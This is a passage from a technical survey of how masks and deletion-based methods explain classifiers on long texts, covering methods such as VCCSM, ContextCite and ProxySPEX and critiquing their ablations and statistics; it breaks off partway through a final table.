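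The penalty on the hidden part matters more for the classifier. It lowers a mask's score when the hidden words still support the same category, which discourages masks that keep only one of several copies. Without it, comprehensiveness falls from 0.518 to 0.304. The penalty thus has a large effect on a property of the whole selection, and it does so through the training goal, without random joint draws.

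### How much of the gain comes from coordination

Only three of these experiments change the coordination and almost nothing else: the comparison of Lei and colleagues' two generators, the comparison of top words with a single stretch, and the removal of Brinner and Zarrieß's reward for width. The comparison between SPECTRA and sparsemax comes close. In these tests, coordination improves the classifier's performance on the selected text by at most three points, on AskUbuntu, where the recurrent generator also kept more of the text. Restricting the mask to a single stretch is clearly harmful. The benefits are larger for agreement with human annotations, most of which are whole sentences or passages. For texts of this length, coordination mainly makes a rationale look more like one a person would choose.

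Most of the coordination in these methods is also local. A bonus for selecting neighbouring words, or a penalty for switching between selecting and skipping, can keep "not" and "good" together in the mask, but it has no effect on two matching sentences ten pages apart. The recurrent generator could in principle handle such a pair, since its memory covers all earlier choices. In a research paper, however, that memory of 30 numbers would have to preserve the relevant choice over thousands of words, and Lei and colleagues tested the generator on reviews of about 145 words and questions of about 70.

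Two newer methods use no random draws, whether independent or joint. The 2025 version of Brinner and Zarrieß's paper still fits one value per word by optimisation. Berman and colleagues' 2026 explainer for DNA computes one value per token from the whole sequence and penalises differences between neighbours, much as Lei and colleagues did ten years earlier. Context can influence each value in both methods, but any link between distant passages must be learned through the training objective.

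## Sentence masks for long documents

Most of the masks compared so far choose words from reviews or short pairs of sentences. Masking whole sentences keeps the number of decisions manageable for very long texts. Two teams trained sentence masks with an information bottleneck. Paranjape and colleagues mask each sentence independently, with a probability that depends on the whole text. Two years later, Luo and colleagues hypothesised that long papers need a mask that also accounts for which other sentences it hides.

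### Separate decisions and a target length

Paranjape and colleagues use two BERT networks. One reads the text and computes a probability for each sentence from the sentence's first and last tokens. The other predicts the label from the kept sentences. The mask blocks the remaining sentences in every layer of the predicting network, so they cannot influence the prediction in weakened form, as masked text does in VMASK.

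The prior's target, and so the share of sentences the finished mask keeps, is 20 to 40 per cent, depending on the dataset. For comparison, Paranjape and colleagues built a version without the prior that penalises masks for exceeding the same target. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, this version kept 4 per cent of sentences instead of the intended 20, while the version with the prior kept 22 per cent. The prior also improved predictions on all five datasets they took from DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and raised token F1 by 1.1 to 4.7 points.

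The table gives the results with the prior, averaged over five training runs. The label scores come from three networks: one is given the full text, one is given what the mask keeps, and one is given only the sentences people marked. The last two columns compare how well this mask and a mask that keeps everything agree with people's markings.

| Dataset | Most sentences per text | Label F1, full text | Label F1, mask | Label F1, human rationale | Token F1, mask | Token F1, keeping everything |
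|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 10 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 | 42.7 | 33.7 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 15 | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| Film reviews | 36 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 25 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Clinical trials | 20 | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 | 6.9 | 6.4 |

The mask hides more than half of each text but lowers the label score by at most 7 points. It agrees poorly with the human annotators. For film reviews and reading comprehension, a mask that keeps everything agrees better, because its perfect recall makes up for its low precision.

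The last two datasets contain long documents, averaging 3,300 and 4,600 tokens. To fit BERT's limit, Paranjape and colleagues cut a single passage of 20 or 25 sentences out of each document and applied the masks only to that passage. For the clinical trials, only 51.8 per cent of these passages contained any of the evidence that people had marked, so no mask could have found the evidence in the others.

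A further experiment suggests that deciding on each sentence separately was not the main obstacle. Paranjape and colleagues kept the decisions separate but gave the network human rationales for a quarter of the training examples. Agreement with human rationales, measured by token F1, rose from 42.7 to 63.9 on FEVER and from 24.9 to 54.0 on MultiRC. The gain was less than a point on film reviews and 4 to 6 points on the two datasets with long documents.

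Some errors came from misreading the context. In a negative review of a sequel, the mask kept sentences that praised the original film, and the network classified the review as positive. Making the masking decisions jointly would not necessarily prevent this, because the network has to recognise which film each sentence is about.

### The hypothesis about research papers

Luo and colleagues call their method *variational contextual consistency sentence masking*, or VCCSM. They use contextual masking to avoid repetition in the explanation, and hypothesise that it works better than independent masking, especially for long documents.

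VCCSM splits a paper at full stops, question marks and semicolons, and reads up to 400 sentences of about 25 words each. An LSTM goes through the sentences and produces a mask value for each one. Training uses the same bottleneck objective as VMASK, with sentences in place of words.

The method section does not define how the LSTM computes the mask. Luo and colleagues begin a sentence that should contain the formula, but it breaks off after the word "where". An LSTM could produce either of two quite different masks. Let $h_j$ be its running summary after sentence $j$, which determines the chance of keeping that sentence. The summary could be

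$$h_j=\text{LSTM}(h_{j-1},x_j)\qquad\text{or}\qquad h_j=\text{LSTM}(h_{j-1},x_j,m_{j-1}).$$

On the left, the summary contains only the text read so far, so the mask is context-conditioned and its values are drawn separately. On the right, the summary also includes the previous mask value, as in Lei and colleagues' recurrent generator, so the mask is joint. Only the joint version fits the stated hypothesis, but the description of the mask fits both versions. The derivation of the training objective is also compatible with both, because it holds for any distribution over masks.

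### Learning from unlabelled papers

Replicating a study is expensive, so few papers have a label. VCCSM also learns from unlabeled papers through *consistency training*, which teaches a network to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. Luo and colleagues change the input by hiding sentences, whereas earlier methods added noise.

For each unlabelled paper, the classifier first reads the full text and makes a prediction $\hat y$. It then learns to make the same prediction from the masked text $z$. The loss for such a paper is

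$$\ell_{un}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(\hat y\mid z)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\big),$$

where $q(\hat y\mid z)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $\hat y$ after reading the masked text, and $q(z)$ is the prior. For labelled papers the true label $y$ replaces $\hat y$. The total loss is $\ell_{su}+\alpha\,\ell_{un}$, with $\ell_{su}$ for the labelled papers and $\alpha$ as the weight of the unlabelled ones.

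The unlabelled papers add no information about which studies replicate, because their training targets are the network's own predictions from the full text. Training on them teaches the network to reproduce those predictions from part of the text, which is very close to what post-hoc accuracy measures. This training should therefore raise post-hoc accuracy whether or not the mask's selections are coordinated.

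### The replication papers and the human-rights cases

The replication data come from *Research Replication Prediction Using Weakly Supervised Learning* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2020). They include 399 labelled papers from eight replication projects in psychology and economics, and 2,170 unlabelled papers from the journals *American Economic Review* and *Psychological Science*. A labelled paper counts as replicable if an independent study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, which was true of 201 papers. Both the 2020 study and VCCSM train on 300 labelled papers and test on the other 99, of which 51 are replicable.

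The papers vary a lot in length. The test papers average 8,343 words and the unlabelled ones 6,647, both below the average of 10,000 that Luo and colleagues gave in 2022. The longest training paper has 68,998 words, of which VCCSM uses only the first 10,000.

For a second test, VCCSM predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case. The data come from *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) and contain 7,100 training cases, 1,380 development cases and 2,998 test cases. Each case has on average about 43 paragraphs of facts. Violations make up half of the training cases but 66 per cent of the test cases, so a classifier that always answers "violation" is right on about two thirds of the test cases. Length matters for these cases, since a standard BERT that read only the first 512 tokens did no better than a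 constant answer, while a version that read every paragraph and then combined them performed best of all the networks tested.

Luo and colleagues treat 2,000 of the training cases as labelled and the other 5,100 as unlabelled. The table gives their main results as percentages. The explanation scores use the top 500 words or the top 20 sentences.

| Method | Replication: accuracy | AOPC | Post-hoc | Human rights: accuracy | AOPC | Post-hoc |
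|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word mask, LSTM | 60.61 | 11.16 | 50.51 | 84.86 | 10.32 | 65.84 |
| Attention to words, BERT | 64.65 | 11.70 | 60.61 | 84.26 | 15.06 | 73.75 |
| Word mask, BERT | 65.66 | 12.05 | 61.62 | 85.06 | 16.30 | 76.38 |
| Extractive summary | 65.66 | 12.86 | 57.58 | 85.39 | 19.57 | 75.52 |
| Attention to sentences, BERT | 65.66 | 13.62 | 62.63 | 85.39 | 22.61 | 81.49 |
| VCCSM, LSTM | 65.66 | 22.19 | 63.64 | 86.06 | 30.53 | 84.22 |
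| VCCSM, BERT | 68.69 | 24.02 | 65.66 | 87.66 | 32.78 | 86.59 |

VCCSM with BERT has the best score in every column. Its lead in AOPC is large on both datasets, and removing its top 20 sentences lowers the predicted probability much more than removing the sentences with the most attention. It correctly classifies three more of the 99 replication papers than the best competing method. On the human-rights cases, it classifies 68 more of the 2,998 correctly, a lead of about 2.6 standard errors if the two methods' errors are unrelated. A lead that size is unlikely to be due to chance in which cases were in the test set, although another training run could still give a different result.

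The selected sentences are still weak explanations of replication predictions. With BERT, the classifier keeps its original prediction for 65 of 99 papers when it sees only the 20 best sentences, while guessing would match about half. The figure is higher for the human-rights cases, at 86.59 per cent, but 20 sentences cover a much larger share of a case than of a research paper. Giving the same answer for every case would also match about two thirds of the predictions if the classifier finds violations about as often as the court did.

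Luo and colleagues also show one paragraph from a psychology paper in which VCCSM highlights sentences with p-values. A p-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. The researchers regard p-values, open data and advance registration of a study as signs of replicability. For this example they selected the top 200 sentences, up to half of what the network reads, so it is not surprising that some contain p-values. The highlighted sentences match the researchers' expectations, which makes the explanation plausible but does not show that the classifier used those sentences.

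### Two papers out of 99

Luo and colleagues tested the hypothesis about context by removing one component of VCCSM at a time, but only for the replication papers.

| Version | Accuracy | AOPC | Post-hoc accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, complete | 68.69% | 24.02% | 65.66% |
| BERT, no contextual masking | 66.67% | 21.16% | 64.65% |
| BERT, no consistency training | 65.66% | 16.38% | 62.63% |
| LSTM, complete | 65.66% | 22.19% | 63.64% |
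| LSTM, no contextual masking | 63.64% | 19.10% | 62.63% |
| LSTM, no consistency training | 62.63% | 14.29% | 60.61% |

All the differences favour the complete method, but the accuracy differences amount to only one or two papers. Without contextual masking, BERT classifies 66 papers correctly instead of 68, and the LSTM classifies 63 instead of 65. Post-hoc accuracy drops by one paper for each network.

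A difference of two papers is too small to be convincing, however the individual errors are analysed. In the most favourable case, the two versions disagree on only two papers and the contextual version is right about both. But if the versions were equally good, one or the other would be right about both papers half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time. If they disagree on more papers, the evidence is weaker still. The same result for both networks adds a little support, but they share test papers and training data.

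The AOPC differences, 2.86 points for BERT and 3.09 for the LSTM, are the best evidence for contextual masking. Their reliability depends on how much the fall in probability varies between papers, which Luo and colleagues do not report. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the effect. Comparing the two versions paper by paper might give a smaller error. Repeated training runs would also help, since the ablation gives a single number for each result, with no spread or significance test.

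Consistency training matters more. Without it, AOPC falls by 7.64 points for BERT and 7.90 for the LSTM, and accuracy and post-hoc accuracy each fall by the equivalent of three papers for both networks. BERT then has the same accuracy and post-hoc accuracy as the baseline that ranks sentences by attention, and its lead in AOPC shrinks from 10.4 points to 2.8. Most of VCCSM's advantage in the main results therefore depends on the unlabelled papers.

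Removing only the contextual masking leaves a much stronger method. With BERT, that version reaches an AOPC of 21.16, compared with 13.62 for the best competing method, and classifies one more paper correctly. If the replacement mask treats each sentence independently, as its label suggests, then independent masking with unlabelled data beats every other method that Luo and colleagues compared. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that independent masking fails on long documents; at most, it performs slightly worse.

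It is also unclear what the comparison isolates, because Luo and colleagues do not describe the mask that replaces the LSTM. If that mask is context-free, like VMASK, even a reliable gain could come entirely from reading the context. The right comparison would have been a context-conditioned mask with separate draws, such as the one Paranjape and colleagues had already published.

The hypothesis is about redundancy, which none of the three scores measures. Suppose the mask without context picks three sentences that report the same result, and the contextual mask picks only one of them. The repetitive selection could get a higher AOPC, because removing all three sentences removes more of the evidence. A direct test would measure how similar the selected sentences are to each other, or have readers count the different findings in them.

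Supporting the claim that context matters *especially* for long documents requires a comparison between lengths, but the ablation covers only one dataset. It could have been repeated on the human-rights cases, which are about a third as long as the test papers. With 2,998 test cases, a two-point gain in accuracy would mean about 60 more cases classified correctly, which is more than two standard errors. The ablation also omits a version with neither contextual masking nor consistency training, so it is unknown whether context would help more or less without unlabelled papers to learn from.

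### How much of a replication prediction a mask can explain

VCCSM can be compared with an earlier black-box model, the best one from Luo and colleagues in 2020. Five simple classifiers voted on a label for each unlabelled paper, and an LSTM then learned from these votes with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. The model classified 71 of 99 test papers correctly from text alone, and 75 when combined with a second model that used the p-value, effect size and sample size. VCCSM with BERT classified 68 correctly. The 2022 paper calls the earlier model the best on this task but leaves it out of the table of results. The two random splits have the same sizes but may contain different papers, so the three-paper gap does not prove that the mask lowers accuracy.

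In the same study, Luo and colleagues removed whole sections from the papers. A plain LSTM classified 61 papers correctly with the full text and 60 without the discussion, conclusion, references and appendix. They attribute the small loss partly to repetition, because the abstract and introduction cover much of the same material as the final sections. Without the title, authors, abstract and introduction, the LSTM classified 58 correctly. These results fit the idea that research papers are repetitive, but they could also occur if the classifier never used the removed sections. Removing the methods and experiments reduced the score to 42, below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that the accuracies are unstable.

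Later studies cast doubt on whether a paper's text predicts replication at all. *Automatically Finding and Categorizing Replication Studies* (2023) trained a simple classifier on 178 papers. Given one paper that replicated and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three more elaborate AI systems, none of which could separate replicable claims from the rest.

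Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, instead had language models simulate the participants of 14 studies. The best model reached an F1 of 77 per cent. However, nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so always answering "replicable" would give an F1 of 78 per cent if "replicable" is the positive class.

A mask can still explain a classifier that is often wrong, but how well it does so depends on the kind of evidence the classifier uses. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* examines differences in linguistic style between papers that replicate and papers that do not, and cites earlier work in which non-replicable studies used more rare word combinations. If a classifier relies on style, its evidence is spread over the whole paper, so no 20 sentences would contain most of it, whether the mask chose them together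 or one at a time. This may be one reason the sentences VCCSM selects preserve so few of the predictions.

### Paragraphs in human-rights cases

A dataset with expert annotations allows a better test of masks on long documents. In 2021, Chalkidis and colleagues published about 11,000 human-rights cases and introduced the task of predicting which of 40 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant claims a state has violated. The court's decisions often refer to numbered paragraphs of the facts, and these references provide a rough rationale for every case. For 50 test cases, a legal expert also marked the paragraphs that support the claims.

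The network takes up to 50 paragraphs of 256 words each. BERT first processes each paragraph separately, and two further layers then combine information across paragraphs. The network scores each paragraph, and the mask keeps those that score above 0.5. This mask is conditioned on context and uses no random draws, so it avoids the problems of separate sampling.

The coordination comes from the training goal, one term of which penalises masks that depart from a target of 30 per cent of the paragraphs. Chalkidis and colleagues also tried Lei and colleagues' penalty for switching between kept and hidden units, but got the best results with its weight set to zero. The paragraphs in these cases make sense by themselves, so favouring unbroken stretches, which helps with word masks, doesn't help here.

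A new term, the *singularity* loss, compares the selection with a random one. During training, the method draws a random mask $Z^r$ of the target size for each case and requires the learned mask $Z$ to give better predictions by a set margin. The size of the penalty also depends on

$$\gamma=1-\cos(Z^r,Z),$$

which is near zero when the two masks select almost the same paragraphs. The loss judges the whole selection at once, even though the network scores each paragraph separately.

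The table gives averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. If the expert marked k paragraphs, agreement is the share of them that are among the mask's top k.

| Training goal | Label F1, rationale only | Label F1, rationale removed | Comprehensiveness | Agreement with expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target length only | 69.5 ± 2.4 | 58.8 ± 1.5 | 0.181 | 51.9 ± 5.7 |
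| Kept and hidden parts must differ | 69.8 ± 0.8 | 59.6 ± 2.7 | 0.156 | 50.9 ± 3.2 |
| Singularity loss | 70.5 ± 0.8 | 55.9 ± 2.8 | 0.204 | 53.6 ± 2.3 |
| Trained on the court's references | 69.2 ± 1.1 | 56.7 ± 6.6 | 0.191 | 51.4 ± 6.7 |

A network without a mask reaches a label F1 of 73.7, so keeping less than a third of the paragraphs lowers the score by only 3 to 5 points. The singularity loss gives the best results on every measure, but its gains in label F1 and agreement are smaller than the variation between runs of the simplest version. Its clearer benefit is that results vary less. All four versions agree with the expert much more than a random selection, whose agreement is 35.1 per cent, but they still miss nearly half of the expert's paragraphs.

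These cases also provide evidence of redundancy. When the classifier receives only the paragraphs that the mask rejected, its label F1 is still between 56 and 60, compared with 31 for random answers. Some of that score may come from leakage, because the layers that combine the paragraphs run before the mask and can pass information from kept paragraphs to hidden ones. But the legal expert, working without a network, also found redundancy. After marking every relevant paragraph, about 36 per cent of the total, the expert found that some of the marked paragraphs could also justify the claims on their own. The paragraphs a mask keeps may therefore give a convincing justification even if the mask omits other relevant facts.

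The networks also treated references to medical examinations as support for a claim of torture, even without concrete evidence of it, a mistake that better coordination would not fix. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) reports other problems in this kind of training data, including artefacts of how researchers built the collection and information related to a case's admissibility. If a classifier learns such a shortcut, one or two sentences may be enough to change its prediction. VCCSM's high AOPC on human-rights cases could partly reflect this sensitivity.

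### Why scoring within sentences can work better

In VCCSM's ablation, access to other sentences appears to help slightly. A study of word-level rationales in long texts found a case in which limiting the context helped a great deal. Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, worked with Longformer, a network that handles long texts by connecting each token to only some of the others. They added *soft attention*, which gives each token $i$ a score $\tilde a_i$ between 0 and 1 and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

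$$a_i=\frac{\tilde a_i^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j \tilde a_j^{\,\beta}} .$$

The classifier uses the weighted average of the tokens, where $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour tokens with high scores. A token belongs to the rationale if its score is above 0.5.

This method had worked well for single sentences, but in long documents nearly all the scores ended up close to 1. The formula allows this because doubling every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the classifier's error doesn't depend on the general level of the scores. Two extra training terms are supposed to set that level. One pushes the lowest score in the document towards 0, and the other the highest towards the document's label. These terms affect only two tokens each time the network reads a document.

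Bujel and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of tokens received such a signal during training. This is consistent with their setup, since two tokens in each of 20 passes through the data make at most 40, or about 6 per cent of their average film review of 686 words. In a paper of 10,000 words, 40 tokens would be only 0.4 per cent. The failure therefore gets worse with length, but it does not depend on whether the decisions are independent.

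Their first repair, *ranked soft attention*, gives every token a signal. It pushes a fixed percentage of the highest scores towards the document's label and the rest towards 0, so the tokens compete for a limited number of places. The second repair keeps this ranking but replaces Longformer with RoBERTa, which processes each sentence separately, so a token's score depends only on its own sentence. The table shows the results on film reviews for rationales of positive and negative verdicts, averaged over three runs.

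| Method | Token F1, positive | Token F1, negative | Document F1, positive | Document F1, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 5.5 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Longformer, soft attention | 6.9 | 8.3 | 93.4 | 93.5 |
| Longformer, ranked soft attention | 14.1 | 19.6 | 92.6 | 93.9 |
| RoBERTa by sentence, ranked soft attention | 25.5 | 27.3 | 91.9 | 90.8 |

Standard soft attention was hardly better than random scores. Ranking roughly doubled its token F1, and reading sentence by sentence raised it by another 8 to 11 points. Bujel and colleagues think RoBERTa learned meaningful scores within each sentence, while Longformer focused on connections across the whole document. The two networks also differ in other ways, so context may not explain all of the gain.

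Reading each sentence separately made classification worse. Document F1 fell by 1 to 3 points on film reviews and by 4 to 8 points on two collections of essays by learners of English. On the essays, the rationales were about as good as with Longformer. Each essay is labeled with the writer's level of English, and the annotators marked grammatical errors. Judging the level apparently requires more than finding errors in separate sentences.

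The experiment measures agreement with people, not faithfulness, and the phrases people mark in film reviews usually make sense within one sentence. A mask that ignores the other sentences can therefore agree with people better than one that uses the whole review. Nobody can yet run the same comparison on texts as long as research papers, because it requires people to mark the evidence word by word. Bujel and colleagues found few long texts with such annotations, and the longest review in their development data has 1,935 words.

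## How much distant passages depend on each other

Deciding separately whether to keep or hide each sentence can make an explanation worse only if a sentence's effect on the classifier's output depends on which other sentences are present. If every sentence added a fixed amount to the output, separate decisions would work as well as joint ones. Researchers can measure how far a real classifier departs from this additive case by hiding passages in different combinations and recording how the output changes.

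### Measuring an interaction

Take two passages, A and B, and leave the rest of the text as it is. Let $f(A,B)$ be the classifier's output when both are visible, $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ the output when only one is, and $f(\text{neither})$ the output when both are hidden. The *interaction* is

$$I(A,B)=f(A,B)-f(A)-f(B)+f(\text{neither}).$$

It is zero when the two passages simply add their separate effects. The table works through the two extreme cases.

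| | Both visible | Only A | Only B | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Either one suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Passages interact positively when a question needs one fact from each of two articles, and negatively when a paper reports the same result in its abstract and its discussion.

Deleting one passage at a time misses the evidence when either of two passages is enough for the classifier. The output stays at 1 whichever one is deleted, so both score zero, although deleting both removes all the evidence. When the classifier needs both, each deletion lowers the output by 1, and the two scores add up to twice the drop from deleting both. Showing one passage at a time has the opposite weakness: it misses the evidence when the classifier needs both passages, because neither raises the output alone. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi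 Idaji and colleagues, 2024) criticises explanations of tissue images on the same grounds.

Testing pairs is not always enough either. If a paper states its result three times, the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 for any two statements as long as the third is visible. The redundancy appears only when a test hides all three statements together.

How much two passages interact also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose that A and B each add 3 to the *log-odds* of a category, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so they never interact on that scale. If the rest of the text leaves the log-odds at 0, the probability is 0.50 with neither passage, 0.95 with one and 0.998 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.41. If the rest of the text puts the log-odds at −6, the interaction is +0.41, and at −3 it is zero. The limits of 0 and 1 on a probability can alone make independent evidence look redundant or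 complementary.

### Hiding several passages at once

*Extend and Explain* (Stremmel, Hill and colleagues, 2022) hides many passages at once to explain how a classifier assigns diagnoses to hospital records. The classifier is a version of Big Bird, a network similar to Longformer that can read up to 32,768 tokens. The paper's *Masked Sampling Procedure* cuts a record into blocks of ten tokens, hides each block with probability 0.1 and measures how far the probability of each diagnosis falls. After many rounds, it compares the average fall when a given block is hidden with the average when it is visible.

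The procedure hides several blocks at once, so it can detect repeated evidence, but only weakly when it hides a tenth of the blocks. If a record states a finding twice, hiding one copy matters only in the tenth of rounds that also hide the other, so each copy has an importance of 0.1. With three copies, the importance drops to 0.01. If the classifier instead needs two blocks together, each has an importance of 0.9. Hiding half of the blocks would give 0.5 in both two-block cases. Repeated evidence would then no longer look unimportant, but a list of importances could not distinguish it from evidence that works only in combination. Stremmel and colleagues chose the rate of 0.1 after one clinician had reviewed explanations produced at several rates.

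To separate the two cases, the procedure has to measure pairs of blocks. If each round hides a tenth of the blocks, the classifier must process 100/0.1² = 10,000 versions of the record to hide every pair together about 100 times. Hiding half of the blocks reduces this to 400. Neither number depends on the record's length. *Sampling and Occlusion*, an earlier method that hides one passage at a time and replaces its neighbours with words from a language model, would need ten billion runs to cover the pairs in a text of 10,000 tokens. Stremmel and colleagues expect distant pieces of medical information to interact, and they use pairs to illustrate how Big Bird combines them. However, two blocks that matter separately also have a large joint effect, so only the part that remains after subtracting their separate effects counts as an interaction.

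The main experiment tested single blocks. Two clinicians independently judged 400 blocks from each of three methods, without being told which method each block came from, and marked those that were informative for the diagnosis.

| Method | Informative, first clinician | Informative, second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7 | 10 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 41 | 45 |
| Masked Sampling Procedure | 72 | 75 |

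The new method found about 1.7 times as many informative blocks as the competing method and ran 20 times faster at the same setting. It is unclear how much of this comes from hiding blocks together, because the two methods explained different sets of 20 records and also differ in what they put around a hidden block. The clinicians still found more than four fifths of the new method's blocks uninformative, and their judgement measures only plausibility.

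Hiding passages one at a time remains common because it is simple. Prasad, Dkaki and Boughanem (2024), in *Explanation Extraction from Hierarchical Classification Frameworks for Long Legal Documents*, explain predictions about whether the Supreme Court of India accepted or rejected a case. Their classifier first condenses each chunk of 512 tokens and then combines the chunks. The explanation method, Ob-HEx, follows the same two levels. It hides one chunk at a time and measures how much the classifier's error rises relative to its original prediction, then does the same for single sentences within a chunk. A sentence's score is

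$$S_j=s\,(L_j-L),$$

where $L$ is the error before hiding the sentence, $L_j$ the error after hiding it, and $s$ the rescaled score of its chunk.

Because of the multiplication, the weakness of single deletions at the chunk level also affects the sentence scores. If two chunks report the same decisive fact, hiding either one may leave the prediction unchanged, so both chunks get a low score. Every sentence in them then ranks low, including the two that state the fact. Sentences that matter only together with a sentence in another chunk pose a different problem, because the lower level tests each sentence only inside its own chunk.

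Prasad and colleagues compared the selected sentences with passages that five legal experts had marked in 56 cases. Agreement, measured by ROUGE-L, a score for shared word sequences, averaged 44.6 per cent, against 40.6 for an earlier method that also ranks sentences by chunk. Ob-HEx's explanations were also shorter. But when they explained a second classifier that predicts the court's decisions better, agreement fell to 41.2 per cent, so agreement with the experts is not a reliable measure of how well a classifier works. The experiment included no joint deletions, so a classifier with strong interactions between chunks could produce the same scores as one with none.

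In *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, Yan, Gui and He (2022) object that word masks such as VMASK don't account for how meanings combine across a document. Their classifier, HINT, gives each sentence one representation for evidence about the label and another for its topic. It links all the sentences in a graph, with stronger links between sentences on similar topics, and combines them into a prediction.

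Yan and colleagues give the example of a hostile film review of six sentences. HINT groups the opening complaint about production values with the closing verdict that the film is "a mess". It also groups two sentences on the plot, and leaves one on the actors and one on an injury on their own. A reader can see from these groups what the reviewer disliked, but not from a list of words like "worst" and "dumbest". Yan and colleagues report that people understood these explanations better than word-level ones, and that the classifier performs about as well as existing classifiers.

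Passages can share a topic without interacting, though. The two general complaints may be redundant for the classifier, or each may add separate unfavourable evidence. To find out, one would have to hide both complaints, then each alone, and apply the formula.

### Additive explanations of long prompts

The largest experiments with joint deletion now concern language models that answer questions about a long prompt. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, want to know which sentences of the prompt led a model to a particular statement. They keep each sentence with probability one half, record how likely the model is to produce the same statement from what remains, and repeat this with new random selections. Then they fit a weighted sum,

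$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_j w_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is visible and 0 otherwise. The fitting method, LASSO, sets the weights of most sentences to zero. Because the left side is on the log-odds scale, the fit avoids the false interactions that come from the limits on probabilities.

The sum has no terms for pairs, yet it often predicts the effect of new deletions well. For one question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to fit the sum for a prompt of 98 sentences. Two sentences produced most of the effect, and removing both changed the log-odds by about the total of their separate effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found high rank correlations between predicted and actual effects on news summaries, on questions about single Wikipedia articles and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles.

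High correlations are weaker evidence against interactions than they seem. Suppose each sentence is visible half the time, and a model outputs 1 when two particular sentences are both visible and 0 otherwise. An additive fit gives each of the two a weight of 0.5, and its predictions still have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true outputs. The weights are the same if either sentence is enough. The share of the variation that an additive fit can explain falls only as the group grows. For $k$ sentences it is $k/(2^k-1)$, whether the model needs all of them or any one of them is enough.

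| Sentences in the group | Variation an additive fit can explain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 5 | 16% |

So a good additive fit rules out large groups but is compatible with strong interactions between pairs.

Sentence weights do not show how sentences depend on each other, as an example from HotpotQA illustrates. The question asks for a musician who released a solo album in 2011 and had also collaborated with King Crimson, and the model answers Steven Wilson. The four highest weights, between 1.46 and 1.82, go to sentences about Wilson's album, its release date, his career and his work with other bands. Answering the question requires both the date and the link to King Crimson, while the sentences on his career may partly replace each other. The weights are nearly equal, so they do not show which sentences are needed together and which are interchangeable. The model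 may also have learned some of the facts in training, in which case hiding the corresponding sentence would change little even though the question requires it.

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested shortened prompts, they gave the model only the top-ranked sentences for a dataset of ordinary search questions. For HotpotQA, they gave it every article that contained a top-ranked sentence, to make the context more complete. In both cases the answers improved when the model saw less irrelevant text.

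Comparing ContextCite with deleting one sentence at a time gives some indirect evidence of interactions. If the effects of deletions on the statement's log-probability simply added up, no method of choosing three or five sentences to remove could beat ranking them by their individual effects. ContextCite matches or beats that ranking across the tests, and wherever it does better, the effects cannot be purely additive. One-at-a-time scores are still a popular target, and *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates them with less computation, for instance by using a smaller model as a stand-in. But even without approximation error, a sentence with an exact copy elsewhere in the prompt scores zero.

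### How much interaction terms improve the fit

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, add the missing terms. They describe the output with a Fourier transform, a sum in which every group $T$ of units has a coefficient:

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S).$$

Here $n$ is the number of units and $S$ runs over all selections of visible units. When $T$ is a pair, $F(T)$ is a quarter of the interaction defined above, averaged over every way of showing and hiding the rest of the text. The average includes selections in which other copies are hidden, so it can detect redundancy among three or more sentences.

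A prompt of 100 sentences has $2^{100}$ coefficients, far too many to compute. SPEX, an earlier method, assumes that only a few are large and searches for those, but it needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 units. ProxySPEX also uses the fact that when a large group interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. It runs the model on random selections of units, fits a series of small decision trees to the results and reads the coefficients off the trees. This takes about a tenth of the runs that SPEX needs for an equally accurate fit.

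When Butler and colleagues took the largest interactions and removed one unit from each, more than 80 per cent of the smaller groups were also among the largest interactions. But this does not mean that part of a group is useful alone. If five sentences affect the classifier's output only when all five are visible, every subset of them has an equally large coefficient, so the group fits this pattern perfectly. It therefore remains difficult to train a mask to find such a group.

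The tests covered three kinds of text task and one that matches images to captions. Adding interactions improved the fit by 15 to 25 per cent on average over an additive one. The additive fit stopped improving as the number of runs grew, while the fit with interactions continued to improve, which suggests a limit on what separate weights can describe. Butler and colleagues also used each fit to choose which units to remove, and removing the units chosen with interactions changed the output over 20 per cent more. SPEX was worse than the additive fit at choosing units to remove on everything except film reviews, because it had too few runs.

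| Text task | Units | Units per text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts of film reviews | Words | 256–512 | Log-odds-type score |
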